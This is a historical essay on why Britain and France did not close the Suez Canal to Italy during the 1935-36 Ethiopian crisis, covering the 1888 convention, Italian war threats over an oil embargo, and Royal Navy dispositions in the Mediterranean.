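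The wartime precedent did not help much in 1935, because Britain was at peace with Italy and wanted to remain so. Britain had denied the canal to enemies it was already fighting, as it would again when Italy entered the Second World War in June 1940, but that did not establish a lawful right to stop another country's ships in peacetime.

The Permanent Court of International Justice, the League's court, had ruled on a similar waterway in 1923. In 1921 Germany had refused to let the *Wimbledon*, a British steamer chartered by a French company, carry munitions for Poland through the Kiel Canal. Germany said that its duties as a neutral prevented it from letting the cargo through, because Poland was still formally at war with Soviet Russia. The court held that Germany had promised free passage in the Treaty of Versailles and that keeping the promise would not breach its neutrality. It cited Suez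 and Panama as canals that warring states had used without making the country on the banks a party to the war. The German judge, Schücking (1923), dissented, arguing in part that Germany had not expressly given up its right to take special measures in wartime.

The judgment favoured Italy, and in one respect the Suez convention of 1888 was stronger than the Treaty of Versailles, on which the court had ruled. Versailles opened the Kiel Canal only to countries at peace with Germany, while the Suez convention had no such restriction. Schücking's dissent would not have helped Britain either, because the signatories of 1888 had expressly agreed not to commit acts of war in the Suez Canal. But the judges did not have to consider a state that had broken the Covenant. Germany had defended itself by claiming neutrality, and League members in 1935 were supposed to take sides.

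### Who could have closed it

The Suez Canal Company ran the canal, supplied the pilots and collected the dues. Pahiatua Herald's *Closing the Suez Canal* (1936) described it as a private Egyptian joint-stock company, but its head office was in Paris and its board was largely French. The Spectator (June 1935) reported that the British government held about seven-sixteenths of the shares, not the majority that many people in Britain assumed, and had ten directors on a board of more than thirty. The company also had its own obligation to keep the canal open. *Closure of the Suez Canal to Israel*, a law article, explains that Egypt's ruler had solemnly promised free navigation in the 1856 concession under which the company built the canal.

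The canal company's directors planned a special meeting in Paris for the first weekend of October 1935 to consider how sanctions might affect them. The French directors expected to attend included Gaston Doumergue, a former president of the republic, and General Maxime Weygand, a former head of the army. *The Suez Canal* (New Zealand Herald, 1935) reported that a company official said a month later that closing the canal was impossible under the convention. De Vogüé went further at the annual meeting the next June, saying that forcibly barring any country's ships would amount to an act of war.

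The company was also earning money from the invasion. Viscount Cranborne, Eden's deputy at the Foreign Office, told the Commons on 19 December that about 250,000 Italian troops had gone south through the canal from February to November and some 20,000 had come back (Hansard). The company charged ten gold francs a head, or about 2.7 million gold francs for the soldiers alone. It could have delayed troopships by refusing them pilots, but it had no forces to stop a captain who went ahead anyway with armed men aboard.

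The canal ran through Egypt, which had been formally independent since 1922, though Britain had kept control of its defence and of imperial communications. Egypt was not a League member, so neither Article 16 nor Article 20 applied to it. British troops were stationed in Cairo and Alexandria. On 5 December, according to Hansard, a speaker in the Commons regretted that an earlier attempt at a treaty had failed, because it would have moved the garrisons to the canal zone, where he said they might have been useful "in certain eventualities". The troops were already close enough to reach the canal quickly, and the fleet was at Alexandria.

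Senior naval officers had not expected the law to settle what Britain did at the canal. In a 1923 letter, included in *Printed papers on the political situation and military policy in Egypt*, the naval commander in the Mediterranean commented on an Admiralty study of how an enemy might block the canal. However much people argued over the legal aspects, he wrote, it was "inconceivable that Great Britain would not take the necessary steps to guard the Canal". He was writing about keeping the canal open, and the Admiralty may not have been as relaxed about closing it to Italy twelve years later. But the letter suggests that Britain would not have let the convention stop it if it had thought its vital interests were at stake.

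Only Britain was in a position to close the canal. It still wanted French agreement, because France had much influence in the Suez Canal Company and the League of Nations, and because Britain might need French help if Italy retaliated.

### The understanding of September 1935

In August 1935 Tecle Hawariate, Ethiopia's envoy in Paris and its delegate at the League, said in an interview reported in *Will Suez Canal Be Closed?* that the League must apply full sanctions if war came, including closure of the canal if possible. He said the League was no longer of any use if it was too timid to offend Italy.

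Hoare and Eden began talks with Laval at Geneva on 10 September. They agreed that if Italy attacked, the League should use economic and financial measures, but nothing that might lead to a naval blockade or the closing of the canal. On 11 September Hoare promised the Assembly that Britain stood for "steady and collective resistance to all acts of unprovoked aggression". The delegates did not know how far this resistance would go, but according to Smith the speech rallied the League to united action.

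Journalists at Geneva learned part of the arrangement. *Pledge to Sanctions?*, a press report of 14 September, quoted the Manchester Guardian's correspondent as saying that Laval had definitely committed France to economic and financial sanctions. The Times correspondent wrote that sanctions, if the League applied them, would begin with economic and financial measures. Neither was reported as saying that Britain and France had already ruled out closing the canal.

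Laval made the exclusion public in December because he needed to defend the Hoare–Laval plan in the French parliament. According to *Violent Uproar*, he told the deputies on 17 December that Article 16 might have drawn France into war, and that he and the British had agreed to economic sanctions but not to military sanctions or a naval blockade. He named the canal on 28 December, in a speech reported in Hong Kong Daily Press' *Laval Government Emerges From Trying Ordeal* (1935). By then Italy had been at war for nearly three months, and Mussolini could read in the newspapers that Britain and France had decided in September not to close his main supply route.

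The British government described the agreement more cautiously. Hansard's *Italy and Abyssinia* records that the Labour member Seymour Cocks asked in 1936 whether Britain had given France any pledge about military sanctions, the canal or a blockade. Cranborne replied that Britain had given no pledge that bound it in future. He said the two governments had simply taken the view in September that collective action should "in the first instance" be confined to certain economic and financial measures. He also repeated that Britain would not act alone in any event.

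Laval and Cranborne both had reasons to slant their accounts. Laval wanted to show deputies who feared war that he had limited the sanctions from the start, and the British did not want to admit that they had secretly promised to spare Italy. The report in The Times that sanctions would "begin" with economic measures gives some support to Cranborne's version. But whether or not Britain was formally bound, it acted as if military measures were excluded. The two governments never moved on to them, and Baldwin still ruled out a blockade in February 1936.

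Other League members might well have refused to support closing the canal. In his resignation speech on 19 December, recorded in Hansard, Hoare said that all the member states appeared to oppose military action and that none except Britain had taken any military precautions. He was defending himself, but Switzerland's refusal in October to join in military measures supports his claim. Britain and France never tested that opposition by asking for a vote.

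### What closing it would have taken

British warships or soldiers would have had to stop any transport that ignored the closure, perhaps with hundreds of troops on board and Italian warships close by. Virginio Gayda, a journalist close to Mussolini's regime, wrote in June 1935 that any nation would treat closure as an explicit act of hostility, in an article quoted by the Southland Times' *Suez Canal* (1935). He added that if the League could close Suez and Gibraltar, it should first put them under international control.

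Britain had its own reason to dislike the idea of the League closing the canal. *The Suez Canal* called closure a "two-edged weapon" because Britain depended on the canal for trade with India, Australia and the Far East. If Britain established that the League could shut the canal to one country, other members might later want to use that power against British shipping or ask for a share in controlling the canal.

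The authorities would also have had to decide which ships to stop. A ban on troop and munitions ships would have spared ordinary Italian trade, but officers would have had to search cargoes to identify the banned ships. A ban on all ships under the Italian flag would have been easier to apply, though Italy could then have tried to charter foreign vessels. Britain could have forbidden its own owners to charter ships to Italy, but not owners in countries outside the League. To stop ships chartered from those owners, the navy would have had to search neutral ships too, and so claim belligerent rights, which ministers wanted to avoid doing.

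Italy could have sent ships round the Cape of Good Hope instead. Massawa is roughly 2,200 nautical miles from Naples through the canal and well over 10,000 by the Cape. At ten knots, a cargo ship would have taken more than six weeks instead of about nine days. Italy would have needed perhaps four times as many ships to land the same tonnage each month, and each voyage would have used far more fuel. Most of the ports on the way belonged to League members or their colonies, which could have refused the ships coal or oil.

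The September story carried by the Manawatu Times assumed that the League could also block this route by stopping Italian supply ships at Gibraltar. That would have cut off the army almost completely. But it would also have meant stopping ships in an international strait that carried much of Italy's other trade, and Italy would have had even more reason to call this a blockade.

Closure after the invasion would have achieved less, because so much of the army was already in East Africa. By Cranborne's figures, about 230,000 more Italian troops had gone out through the canal than had returned by the end of November. Ristuccia judges that Italy already had enough stores to win despite non-military action, but that does not include closure. If the canal had closed in October or November, the loss of supplies might well have prevented Badoglio's offensives of February and March, or at least delayed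 them until the summer rains. By March, closure would probably have been too late to save the Ethiopian armies in the north.

Closure would have been most effective before the invasion, when much of the army was still in Italy, but the League had the weakest legal case for it then. Article 16 applied only after a member had gone to war. Eden later told the Commons that members had no general obligation to take repressive action under Article 11, which dealt with threats to peace, and that a proposal for it would have found no support. Britain could still have warned Mussolini in the summer that it would ask for closure if he attacked. A warning would not have breached the convention, and it might have made him reconsider the risk to an army that he could supply only by sea. It would also have committed Britain to a step that it and France were about to rule out.

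### The calls for closure in April and May 1936

Demands to close the canal grew as the Ethiopian armies collapsed. On 9 April Mander asked the government to propose either an oil embargo or a ban on Italian ships carrying troops or munitions through the canal. Cranborne referred him to an earlier answer, according to Hansard. Later that month Lord Lytton announced that the League of Nations Union, a large British campaigning body, would urge the government to close the canal and stop Italy from exploiting its victories. A writer in *La Tribuna*, a Rome newspaper, responded that "to warlike acts we will reply with warlike acts", according to the New Zealand Herald's *The Suez Canal* (1936).

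The use of poison gas made keeping the canal open harder to justify. On 29 April, according to Hansard, Lieutenant-Commander Fletcher told the Commons that the canal authorities' returns indicated that Italy was shipping poison gas or its ingredients through the canal. He asked what Britain was doing to stop this illegal traffic. Eden began his reply with what the League had already done about reports of gas attacks.

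Vyvyan Adams, a Conservative who supported the League, raised closure again on 6 May, the day after the Italians entered Addis Ababa. He asked Eden to seek the League Council's authority to deny Italian ships the canal, arguing that the existing sanctions were slow and an oil embargo might not work. Eden asked him to wait for the afternoon's debate. Adams then asked what the fleet had been doing in the eastern Mediterranean for six months if it was not there for this purpose. Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1936) also records the objection that closure would lead to a European war, and a suggestion that Britain might close the canal by sinking "a few militant pacifists" in it.

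The government gave its fullest answer in the debate that followed (Hansard, 1936). Labour's opening speaker quoted Article 16 and accused ministers of applying only small parts of it. He wanted a complete economic boycott, and he denied that Labour had ever proposed going to war with Italy. Eden replied that in 1921 the Assembly had agreed to let sanctions begin mildly and grow stricter, because the United States had stayed out of the League. He said the government had always known that the 1935 sanctions would work slowly, and that only closing the canal could have been effective immediately. But closing it would have required military action and, in his judgement, must have led to war.

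Eden then asked the Labour members whether they would have closed the canal. If not, he said, they had no grounds for criticising him; if so, they should not have voted against money for rearmament, since "you cannot close the Canal with paper boats". He insisted that the government had held back out of horror of war, not fear of losing one. His point about rearmament was effective against a party that wanted strong sanctions and opposed rearmament, but it did not answer the demand for a full economic boycott, which Labour's speaker had separated from military action.

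Eden raised the law only after all this, when he asked members to suppose that Britain had decided to advocate closure. He read out Article I of the 1888 convention and concluded that the canal "could not have been closed except by League action". This was a sound argument against Britain acting alone, but in making it Eden conceded that the League could have closed the canal lawfully. The convention therefore cannot explain why Britain never asked the League to do so. The decision went back to the September understanding, which Laval had attributed to the danger of war. Cranborne's official account of it did not mention the convention. Ministers had already decided not to act alone, and the law gave them a good reason for that and a convenient further argument for leaving the canal open.

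Eden's last point was that the League would never have passed a unanimous resolution for closure. Opposition members called out that he had not given it the chance. Eden was probably right about the vote, since many governments had accepted economic sanctions only because they were not military. But in October the League had got round the lack of unanimity by setting up the Co-ordination Committee. Because Britain and France did not want the canal closed, they did not look for a similar way to authorise closure.

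On 25 May Oliver Locker-Lampson, a Conservative, asked Baldwin to appoint a commission on how to keep future aggressors from using the canal for war. Baldwin replied that he did not think this would achieve any useful purpose (Hansard).

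## The fear that Italy would answer with war

When Eden told the Commons in May 1936 that closing the canal must have led to war with Italy, he was repeating an argument that Hoare and Laval had used against an oil embargo the winter before. The argument depended on four claims:

1. Mussolini would treat an oil embargo, or closure of the canal, as an act of war.
2. He meant it, and would attack.
3. Most of the fighting would fall on Britain.
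4. The war would cost Britain more than it could gain by saving Ethiopia.

Ministers had plenty of evidence that Italy was making threats. They knew much less about whether Mussolini would carry them out.

### The Italian warnings

The American ambassador in Rome took the danger of war seriously even before the invasion. On 10 September 1935 Long (1935), in *The Ambassador in Italy (Long) to the Secretary of State*, told Washington that Italy would meet opposition from any quarter with a mass attack. About a week later he spent an hour with Mussolini, who said he had a million men under arms, a competent navy and an air force "with a certain superiority". Mussolini promised to leave other countries alone if they treated Ethiopia as a purely colonial matter, but added, "I will not permit interference from any source." Long came away convinced that only force would stop Mussolini, and that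 Mussolini felt able to handle Britain too.

Mussolini did not tell Long what he would count as interference, but he was more precise in his speech of 2 October, on the eve of the invasion. He said Italy would meet economic sanctions with discipline and sacrifice, military sanctions with military measures, and acts of war with acts of war. Taken literally, this meant that an ordinary trade ban would not lead to fighting. But Mussolini could decide for himself which sanctions were military, and when the League took up an oil embargo, Italian officials and newspapers began to class it as a military sanction.

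The most important warnings went to Laval in late November, as the Committee of Eighteen prepared to discuss a date for the embargo. Mussolini told him that Italy would regard an oil embargo as "an unfriendly act", according to Together We Learn's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*. Diplomats used this phrase for serious warnings, sometimes before breaking off relations, but it did not commit a government to war.

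Newspapers carried warnings that Italy might retaliate. *Italian Resentment*, a press report in New Zealand's digital newspaper archive, Papers Past, linked the embargo to Italy's decision to suspend three months' leave for some 100,000 soldiers. It said that Italians could see an embargo only as a deliberately hostile act "of a military character" that justified some kind of military retaliation. Another report in the archive said that Mussolini had certainly threatened France with very serious consequences, but that it was not known whether he had sent Britain a similar message. A dispatch from Ottawa on 2 December, also in Papers Past, mentioned threats to bomb the British navy.

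Laval reportedly responded by telling Vittorio Cerutti, the Italian ambassador in Paris, that France would support Britain against an Italian attack in the Mediterranean. Papers Past's *Firm Warning to Italy* repeated the story from two London newspapers. A few days later the Italians denied that they had ever meant to treat wider sanctions as a cause for war. Well-informed people in Paris did not believe the denial, according to Papers Past. But it suggests that the Italians were willing to soften their public language once they met some resistance.

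The statement that an oil embargo "would extend sanctions from the economic to the military sphere" came from the Italian Foreign Office's spokesman in January 1936. He made it in a published comment on Roosevelt's neutrality bill, then before Congress, and Long (1936) cabled the comment to Washington on about 13 January. The spokesman added that an embargo would have a character of "unconcealed hostility", and he presented all this as a position Italy had already stated. He did not threaten an attack, but said an embargo would require Italy to reconsider its position, apparently meaning its relations with the League. He also claimed that Italy could meet all its needs with or without an embargo, which made it harder to believe that one would drive the country to war.

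In early February a Milan newspaper carried an article that many people believed Mussolini had written or inspired. Ashburton Guardian's *Menace to Peace* (1936) quotes its warning that an embargo would "develop automatically into a blockade", and that a blockade would mean a war of slaughter in Europe. An embargo could have led to a blockade, because if American companies had replaced the oil that League members withheld, supporters of sanctions might well have asked the navies to stop the tankers. Baldwin privately opposed any blockade, but Mussolini could not be sure of that.

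The ambassadors raised the subject again as the Committee of Eighteen prepared to meet in March. Cerutti warned Flandin that an oil embargo would bring considerable danger, and said that Dino Grandi, the ambassador in London, had given Eden a similar warning. The Press' *Italy Sounds a Warning* (1936), citing the Daily Mail's Paris correspondent, reported that Italy would not allow Geneva to endanger the safety of its armies. The report was dated 24 February, and two days later the British Cabinet decided to support an embargo anyway. Even when Mussolini warned Flandin about the League and Locarno in early March, a serious matter for France, he did not threaten to attack anyone.

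The warnings support the claim that Mussolini would call an oil embargo a military measure, but they are weaker evidence that he had promised to answer it with war. The most violent warnings came from unnamed sources in the press, and those that newspapers and diplomats attributed to particular Italian officials usually left the consequences vague.

### What British and French ministers believed

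Hoare gave the government's view of Italy's threats in his resignation speech on 19 December, recorded in Hansard. He said that reports had come in "from all sides" that Italy would regard an oil embargo as a military sanction or an act involving war, and that no responsible government could ignore them. He thought the danger arose because the embargo might work, since Italy would have more reason to resist if the oil producers outside the League took a full part.

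Sir Eric Drummond, the British ambassador in Rome, also warned privately that sanctions could bring on a surprise attack, according to Holt's *No more Hoares to Paris*, a 2011 study of British policymaking in the crisis. Vansittart passed these warnings to the heads of the armed services. Eyres Monsell and others cited intelligence reports that Italy planned to attack Britain, and ministers worried most about Egypt and Malta. Vansittart opposed an oil embargo because he believed Mussolini would treat it as an act of war.

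But *The Ambassador in France (Straus) to the Secretary of State* reports that Vansittart, in Paris on 9 December for the talks with Laval, told an American diplomat that sanctions were hurting Italy and that it greatly feared their extension to oil. He thought Mussolini was closer than before to seeing that "the game was nearly up". Britain and France would use this fear by offering to postpone the oil question if Mussolini accepted their plan as a basis for negotiation. Vansittart added that Mussolini's unstable judgement might upset all these calculations. He therefore thought the threat of an embargo was useful for bargaining, but imposing one was too dangerous.

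Laval took a similar position during Hoare's visit, arguing that everything possible should be tried before an embargo did irreparable damage, and that European peace was worth some sacrifice. Papers Past's *Peace Efforts* took this account from a London newspaper's Paris correspondent. Laval also had more to lose than Hoare from a quarrel short of war. France and Italy had recently agreed to withdraw troops from their common frontier, which was worth 200,000 men to the French army, according to the press report that described Mussolini's threats to France.

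British ministers had good reason to think that any Italian attack would fall on Britain first. Britain had a fleet at Alexandria and a garrison in Egypt, next to Italian Libya, and its press and politicians had led the campaign for sanctions. On 22 October the government assured the Commons that France and the rest of the League would join Britain in resisting an isolated attack, "inconceivable though such madness might be" (quoted in Hansard's *Foreign policy*). By December Hoare was less sure, telling the Commons that he expected Britain to defeat Italy but feared it might have to fight without the other powers' full support. According to Documents on Irish Foreign Policy, Eden told the Dominions' representatives that the French were willing to help but had prepared for war only on the German frontier.

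Holt shows that Chatfield, the Chiefs of Staff and Eden all expected Britain to defeat Italy. But they worried about losing ships that Britain might need against Japan or Germany, and about driving Mussolini towards Hitler. Few people in the government thought Britain would gain anything even from a successful war. Britain's direct interests in Ethiopia were small, mainly the waters of Lake Tana, which feed the Blue Nile, and some trade.

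But an embargo might have done more than save Ethiopia. An American diplomat reported, in a letter reproduced by the online library ibiblio, that most delegates at Geneva considered the oil embargo a "test of strength" between the League and Mussolini and wanted it as a precedent for use against Germany. Vansittart, who feared Germany more than almost anyone else in the government did, told the diplomat in Paris that a success for sanctions would discourage future aggression. If ministers weighed the losses from a naval war only against British interests around Lake Tana, they left out this deterrent effect, which their own chief adviser had recognised.

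### The "mad dog" act

British officials feared what they called a "mad dog" act, meaning a sudden Italian attack on British forces even though Italy would lose the resulting war. Carrying out his threats would have harmed Mussolini's own campaign, because bombing the fleet in response to a League oil embargo would give Britain a reason to close the canal and cut off his army in East Africa. Ministers were unsure whether he was careful enough to be deterred by this.

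A threat of this kind can work even if the other side thinks it is probably empty. Suppose an embargo had one chance in ten of saving Ethiopia, and a war would do Britain twice as much harm as saving Ethiopia would do good. The embargo would then do more harm than good, on average, if the chance of an attack was higher than one in twenty. In general, if *p* is the chance of an attack, *C* the harm from war, *q* the chance that the embargo succeeds and *V* the benefit of success, the threat deters whenever *pC* is greater than *qV*. Ministers did not set out the problem this way, but it helps to explain why doubts about the embargo and fear of war reinforced each other, since the less ministers expected from an embargo, the less risk they would run for it.

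Mussolini also benefited if others thought he could not turn back. When Long suggested a compromise in September, Mussolini replied that it was too late and that his soldiers in Africa "could not be controlled" and would act on their own. He may have been exaggerating, since De Bono's troops crossed the frontier only when he ordered it. But a leader who seems to have lost control of events is harder to bargain with, because an opponent cannot rely on his good sense. The American economist Thomas Schelling later analysed such threats, in which some of the danger comes from what neither side fully controls.

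The weakness in this reasoning is that the chance of an attack did not depend only on Mussolini's temperament. Britain and France could reduce it by preparing for an attack together and telling him so, as Laval reportedly did in November. If they accepted the risk and gave way, they would also show him that threats worked. Baldwin, who did not want a war, thought Hoare's fear of one was excessive, according to Holt.

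### Italian preparations and the advice Mussolini received

Italy prepared for a wider war, but most of its preparations could have served either an attack or a bluff. In late November it moved large quantities of ammunition to the south and cancelled leave for the Black Shirts, the Fascist militia. Papers Past's *Military Gesture* also reported that fewer than 30,000 soldiers remained at the Brenner Pass, on the frontier with Austria, down from 500,000 in the summer. Newspapers guessed that Mussolini might send men towards Egypt or France. But no one had seen troops moving to the French frontier, where observers would almost certainly have noticed them.

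The Italian fleet was ready by January. The American naval attaché visited Taranto, where most of it had gathered, and found the ships highly efficient and prepared for an emergency, the officers calm and the men in good spirits. But Long, who reported this, learned the same week that Italy was withdrawing two more divisions from Libya for the war in East Africa and would replace them with a smaller mechanised force.

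This transfer is hard to reconcile with a plan to invade Egypt. Mussolini had put soldiers in Libya to worry the British, and he was now moving them beyond the canal, where Britain could cut them off. Mechanised troops were useful in the desert, however, and the smaller force may have been better suited to a raid or a defence than two infantry divisions. Fulvio Suvich, the junior minister at the Italian Foreign Ministry, told Long that he expected no oil embargo from the next League meeting and seemed unconcerned about the British fleet. The Italians may have felt safe moving the divisions because they thought their threats had already worked.

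Mussolini's military advisers were much less confident than his newspapers sounded. Badoglio, chief of the general staff before he took over in Ethiopia, warned him in the summer of 1935 that a war with Britain could ruin Italy. The head of the navy, Admiral Domenico Cavagnari, did not believe that his fleet could win a long war against the British. He had only two old battleships ready for service because the shipyards were rebuilding the other two. The Italians had more hope of doing damage with bombers and submarines in the first days. In the autumn the navy also began work on torpedoes that divers could ride into a defended harbour, but these were far from ready.

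This advice is strong evidence that a deliberate war would have been irrational for Italy, but it does not prove that Mussolini would have avoided one. He had overruled cautious soldiers before. Badoglio had also doubted the invasion of Ethiopia, which went ahead and succeeded.

Mussolini had intelligence about Britain to weigh against his generals' warnings. Italian military intelligence obtained confidential papers through a source on the staff of the British embassy in Rome, and Italian codebreakers read some British diplomatic messages. One of the papers was the June 1935 report of a British government committee under Sir John Maffey, which concluded that Britain had no vital interest in Ethiopia that required it to resist an Italian conquest. A Rome newspaper published the report in February 1936, while the British Cabinet was considering oil sanctions. Italian officials later claimed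 they had also learned that the British fleet was short of ammunition.

The stolen papers would have encouraged Mussolini to make threats, because he learned from them that his opponents badly wanted to avoid a war. They would not necessarily have encouraged him to start one. The Maffey committee had considered whether Ethiopia was worth fighting for, and an attack on Malta or the fleet would have given Britain a different reason to fight. But if Mussolini believed the reports about ammunition, he might have expected a surprise attack to succeed. On balance, Italian intelligence probably made him bolder in his threats and more confident that he would not have to carry them out.

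### The remark to Hitler

The best-known evidence that the threats were empty comes from the memoirs that Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, wrote after the Second World War. Schmidt recorded Mussolini telling Hitler that an oil embargo would have forced him to leave Ethiopia within a week. If Mussolini meant it, he had expected to withdraw if an embargo was imposed, and his warnings to Laval were a bluff that saved his campaign.

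Historians have usually quoted the remark to show that an embargo would have worked. The Swiss historian Aram Mattioli does so, giving the period as eight days, according to Indra's student thesis, *Reassessing the topic of oil sanctions in the Second Italo-Abyssinian War* (2024). The two versions need not conflict, because German speakers commonly say "eight days" when they mean a week. Indra advises caution because nobody knows how seriously Mussolini meant the comment and later research tends to contradict it.

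That caution is justified because the remark rests on one man's memory of a conversation, published more than ten years later. Mussolini was also talking to an ally after he had won, and a story of a narrow escape exaggerated both his own nerve and British timidity. The claim about a week does not account for Italy's oil stocks, nor does it fit the recollections of Felice Guarneri, who managed Italy's foreign trade. Ristuccia quotes him as saying that the large oil companies operating in Italy had formally promised to keep supplying it even if the League imposed an embargo.

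The remark is more useful as evidence of Mussolini's state of mind, because it has some support from the time. Together We Learn reports that Aloisi, his delegate at the League, later admitted that Mussolini had been "extremely nervous" about an extension of sanctions to oil. Vansittart had the same impression in December 1935. But Mussolini's nervousness does not establish whether he would have fought. A ruler who fears an embargo has a strong reason to bluff to prevent it, and he may also be more dangerous if the bluff fails. Mussolini's reported words to Hitler suggest a bluff, since he spoke of withdrawing rather than attacking, but he never had to make that choice.

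### Bluff or real danger

Winston Churchill, a Conservative backbencher during the crisis, wrote in his history of the Second World War that Mussolini had bluffed successfully and that Hitler had drawn conclusions from it. His main argument was that Britain was so much stronger at sea that Mussolini would not have dared to fight a determined British government. Some journalists had reached a similar view by the end of November 1935, when a report in Papers Past described Mussolini as trying to deter supporters of an embargo "by playing on their fears". The pessimism of Badoglio and Cavagnari, which Parliament could not have known about, gives this view more support than it had at the time.

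Other historians treat the risk as real. Bruce Strang argues that an oil embargo might have provoked an attack on League members and that tougher sanctions could have led to a wider war. Strang (2024), in *Collective failure*, also attributes the invasion to Mussolini's militarism and his belief in a struggle for survival between nations. Mussolini might therefore not have weighed the odds as his admirals did. But Strang does not claim that fear of war was enough to stop the embargo. According to Indra, his earlier article on oil sanctions, "The Worst of All Worlds", put more weight on the League's lack of control over the oil market. In that account, the British became more afraid of escalation once they thought an embargo was unlikely to work.

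Holt examines what British ministers believed more than whether they were right. He concludes that their fears came mainly from reasoned judgement about how other states would act, though he adds that such reasoning can still produce mistakes. This is a fair defence of their caution in November and December 1935. They had intelligence reports and warnings from their ambassador, and they could see Italian military movements, but they could not read Badoglio's advice to Mussolini.

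The British Cabinet's decision in February 1936 to support an oil embargo makes the danger of war look smaller. The ambassadors had just repeated their warnings, but ministers had decided that the threats were not very credible. If they had decided this in early December, Mussolini might have faced an embargo during the Ethiopian counter-attack.

Two later wars show that a weaker country could attack a stronger one in similar circumstances, but Italy was in a worse position to do so in 1935. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, about four months after Washington cut off its oil, but it hoped to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Italy had no comparable oilfields within reach, and attacking the British fleet would have used up fuel without securing any more. Mussolini did declare war on Britain in June 1940, although his forces were not ready. By then Germany had almost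 defeated France, and he expected to share in a quick victory. In the winter of 1935 he had no such ally, most of his best equipment was going to Africa, and Germany was still a rival for influence in Austria.

An oil embargo in December 1935 probably would not have led Mussolini to attack Britain, though ministers could not have ruled it out. A single air raid on the fleet would have been more likely than a planned war, and even that would have been less likely if France had made its support for Britain clear.

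Closing the canal would have been more dangerous than oil sanctions, because a collision or a nervous captain could have started the fighting without an order from Rome. If Mussolini had accepted closure, he could also hardly have presented it as anything but a defeat. In April 1936, when campaigners in Britain demanded closure, a Times correspondent quoted in *The Suez Canal* reported that people in Rome increasingly spoke in private of war with Britain as possible or even probable.

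## What the Royal Navy could do, and what it needed from France

Britain's admirals expected to beat Italy if Mussolini attacked. Chatfield was sure that Italy would lose "if Italy is mad enough to challenge us", and he told the heads of the army and air force that he doubted the Italian navy would ever be efficient at sea. According to Defence-in-Depth's *Italian influences on British imperial defence grand strategy 1935-43* (2017), all the senior officers and politicians thought a resounding British victory was the most likely result. But, as Holt also found, they feared losing ships that Britain might need against Germany or Japan.

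In *The Royal Navy and the Ethiopian Crisis of 1935-1936* (1970), the American historian Arthur Marder examined the navy's role soon after the government opened its papers. Later historians have paid more attention to the Italian side, particularly to how a weaker navy and air force tied down so much of the British fleet.

### The move from Malta and the reinforcements

On 1 August 1935 the Labour member Seymour Cocks asked in the Commons whether the government would reinforce the Mediterranean Fleet. Eyres Monsell answered "No, Sir", according to Hansard. The fleet's main base was then Malta, a British colony about 60 miles south of Sicily. On 29 August the fleet sailed for the eastern Mediterranean, and it did not use Malta as its base again until July 1936.

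Baldwin told the Commons in December, also in Hansard, that the fleet had left on the date already set for its autumn cruise and had dropped its visits to Italian ports because the Italian press was attacking Britain. This was probably true of the sailing date, but it does not explain why the ships stayed away for almost a year. Defence-in-Depth attributes the withdrawal from Malta to fear of the Italian air force.

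Most of the fleet went to Alexandria. Réti writes in *British Naval Policy in the Mediterranean 1935-1939* that Alexandria could hold more ships than any other harbour in the region, but not all of them, so the navy kept others at Haifa, Port Said and Gibraltar. In September the Admiralty sent two battlecruisers, the *Hood* and the *Renown*, to Gibraltar from the Home Fleet, which guarded Britain. Battlecruisers had a battleship's guns but were faster and usually had less armour. At Gibraltar the two ships could block the western exit from the Mediterranean and still get home within a few days.

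The rest of the Home Fleet waited at Portland on the English Channel, ready to sail. Some in London feared that sending too many ships at once might start the war the ships were meant to deter. On 31 October the Australian cruiser *Sydney* was ordered to join a British squadron in the Mediterranean, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia's *Australian Naval History on 31 October 1935*.

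The table uses Réti's figures. The national totals date from February 1935 and exclude ships under construction. Capital ships are battleships and battlecruisers.

| | Britain and Empire, total | British ships in the Mediterranean, October 1935 | Italy, total | France, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 15 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Aircraft and seaplane carriers | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cruisers | 51 | 20 | 24 | 20 |
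| Destroyers | 161 | 50 | 94 | 70 |
| Submarines | 51 | 17 | 59 | 96 |

Only two of Italy's four battleships were ready for service. Defence-in-Depth counts seven British capital ships instead of eight: five battleships to Italy's two, and two battlecruisers, a type Italy lacked. The two counts may refer to slightly different dates. By either count, Italy had little hope of winning a fleet action.

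Italy was much stronger in small vessels. It had more than three times as many submarines as Britain in the Mediterranean and nearly twice as many destroyers, and it could use almost all of them close to home. A submarine or a torpedo boat could sink a battleship, so the British could win every engagement between big ships and still lose some of their own.

The British could have done Italy great harm in return. British ships at Port Said and Alexandria could have cut off the Italian army in East Africa and the garrison in Libya, and ships at both ends of the Mediterranean could have stopped much of Italy's seaborne trade. Réti thinks a war with Britain would have caused the Italian economy to collapse totally. He adds that closing the Turkish straits, through which Italy's Black Sea oil came, would easily have stopped the African campaign. "Easily" is too strong, since Italy had oil in store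 and could buy more elsewhere. Turkey had also promised in 1923 to keep the straits open to merchant ships, although it could have stopped enemy ships if it had entered the war.

### Air attack on the fleet in harbour

*The Growing Tension in the Middle East*, the first chapter of the British official history of the Mediterranean war, identifies only two immediate causes of anxiety in 1935: air attack on the fleet at anchor and the sea routes to Egypt. The fleet had virtually no anti-aircraft ammunition beyond what the ships carried, and a few heavy raids would have used up most of that. Alexandria's other air defences were extremely weak.

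Since the fleet could not protect itself for long, the Royal Air Force would have had to bomb the Italian airfields in Cyrenaica, the eastern half of Libya. Its light bombers in the Middle East could not easily reach them. The Italians had just brought in a new bomber, the Savoia 81, which the British believed was faster than British fighters and could operate some 200 miles farther than British bombers. The British therefore needed landing grounds almost on the Libyan frontier, with fuel and stores already in place.

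The army then had to defend those landing grounds, although it would have preferred to let an invader come to it across the desert. The British planned their forward base at the small port of Matruh, but the coastal railway from Alexandria ended at Fuka, 40 miles short. The port could handle little cargo and was unreliable in winter, and there were too few lorries to carry everything from the railhead. Protecting the battleships in Alexandria harbour therefore depended partly on extending the railway, which reached Matruh only in February 1936, when the Ethiopian armies were collapsing.

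The troops in Egypt also had to guard the canal against sabotage and against ships sunk to block it, and to watch some 80,000 Italian residents. They had to be ready for riots, because the Egyptian government was weak and much of the public disliked the British almost as much as the Italians. An appreciable part of the reinforcements went to these duties. According to the official history, an Italian invasion from Libya was not particularly likely at the time.

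British intelligence on the Italian bombers was poor, and according to Defence-in-Depth, officials accepted greatly inflated reports of the bombers' performance without much question. Drummond, in Rome, gave some credit to a rumour of a "suicide squadron" of up to 200 volunteers who would crash their aircraft into British ships, or perhaps into London. Later reports described an air force unfit for a major war, with a small number of highly trained pilots and a much larger number of ordinary ones.

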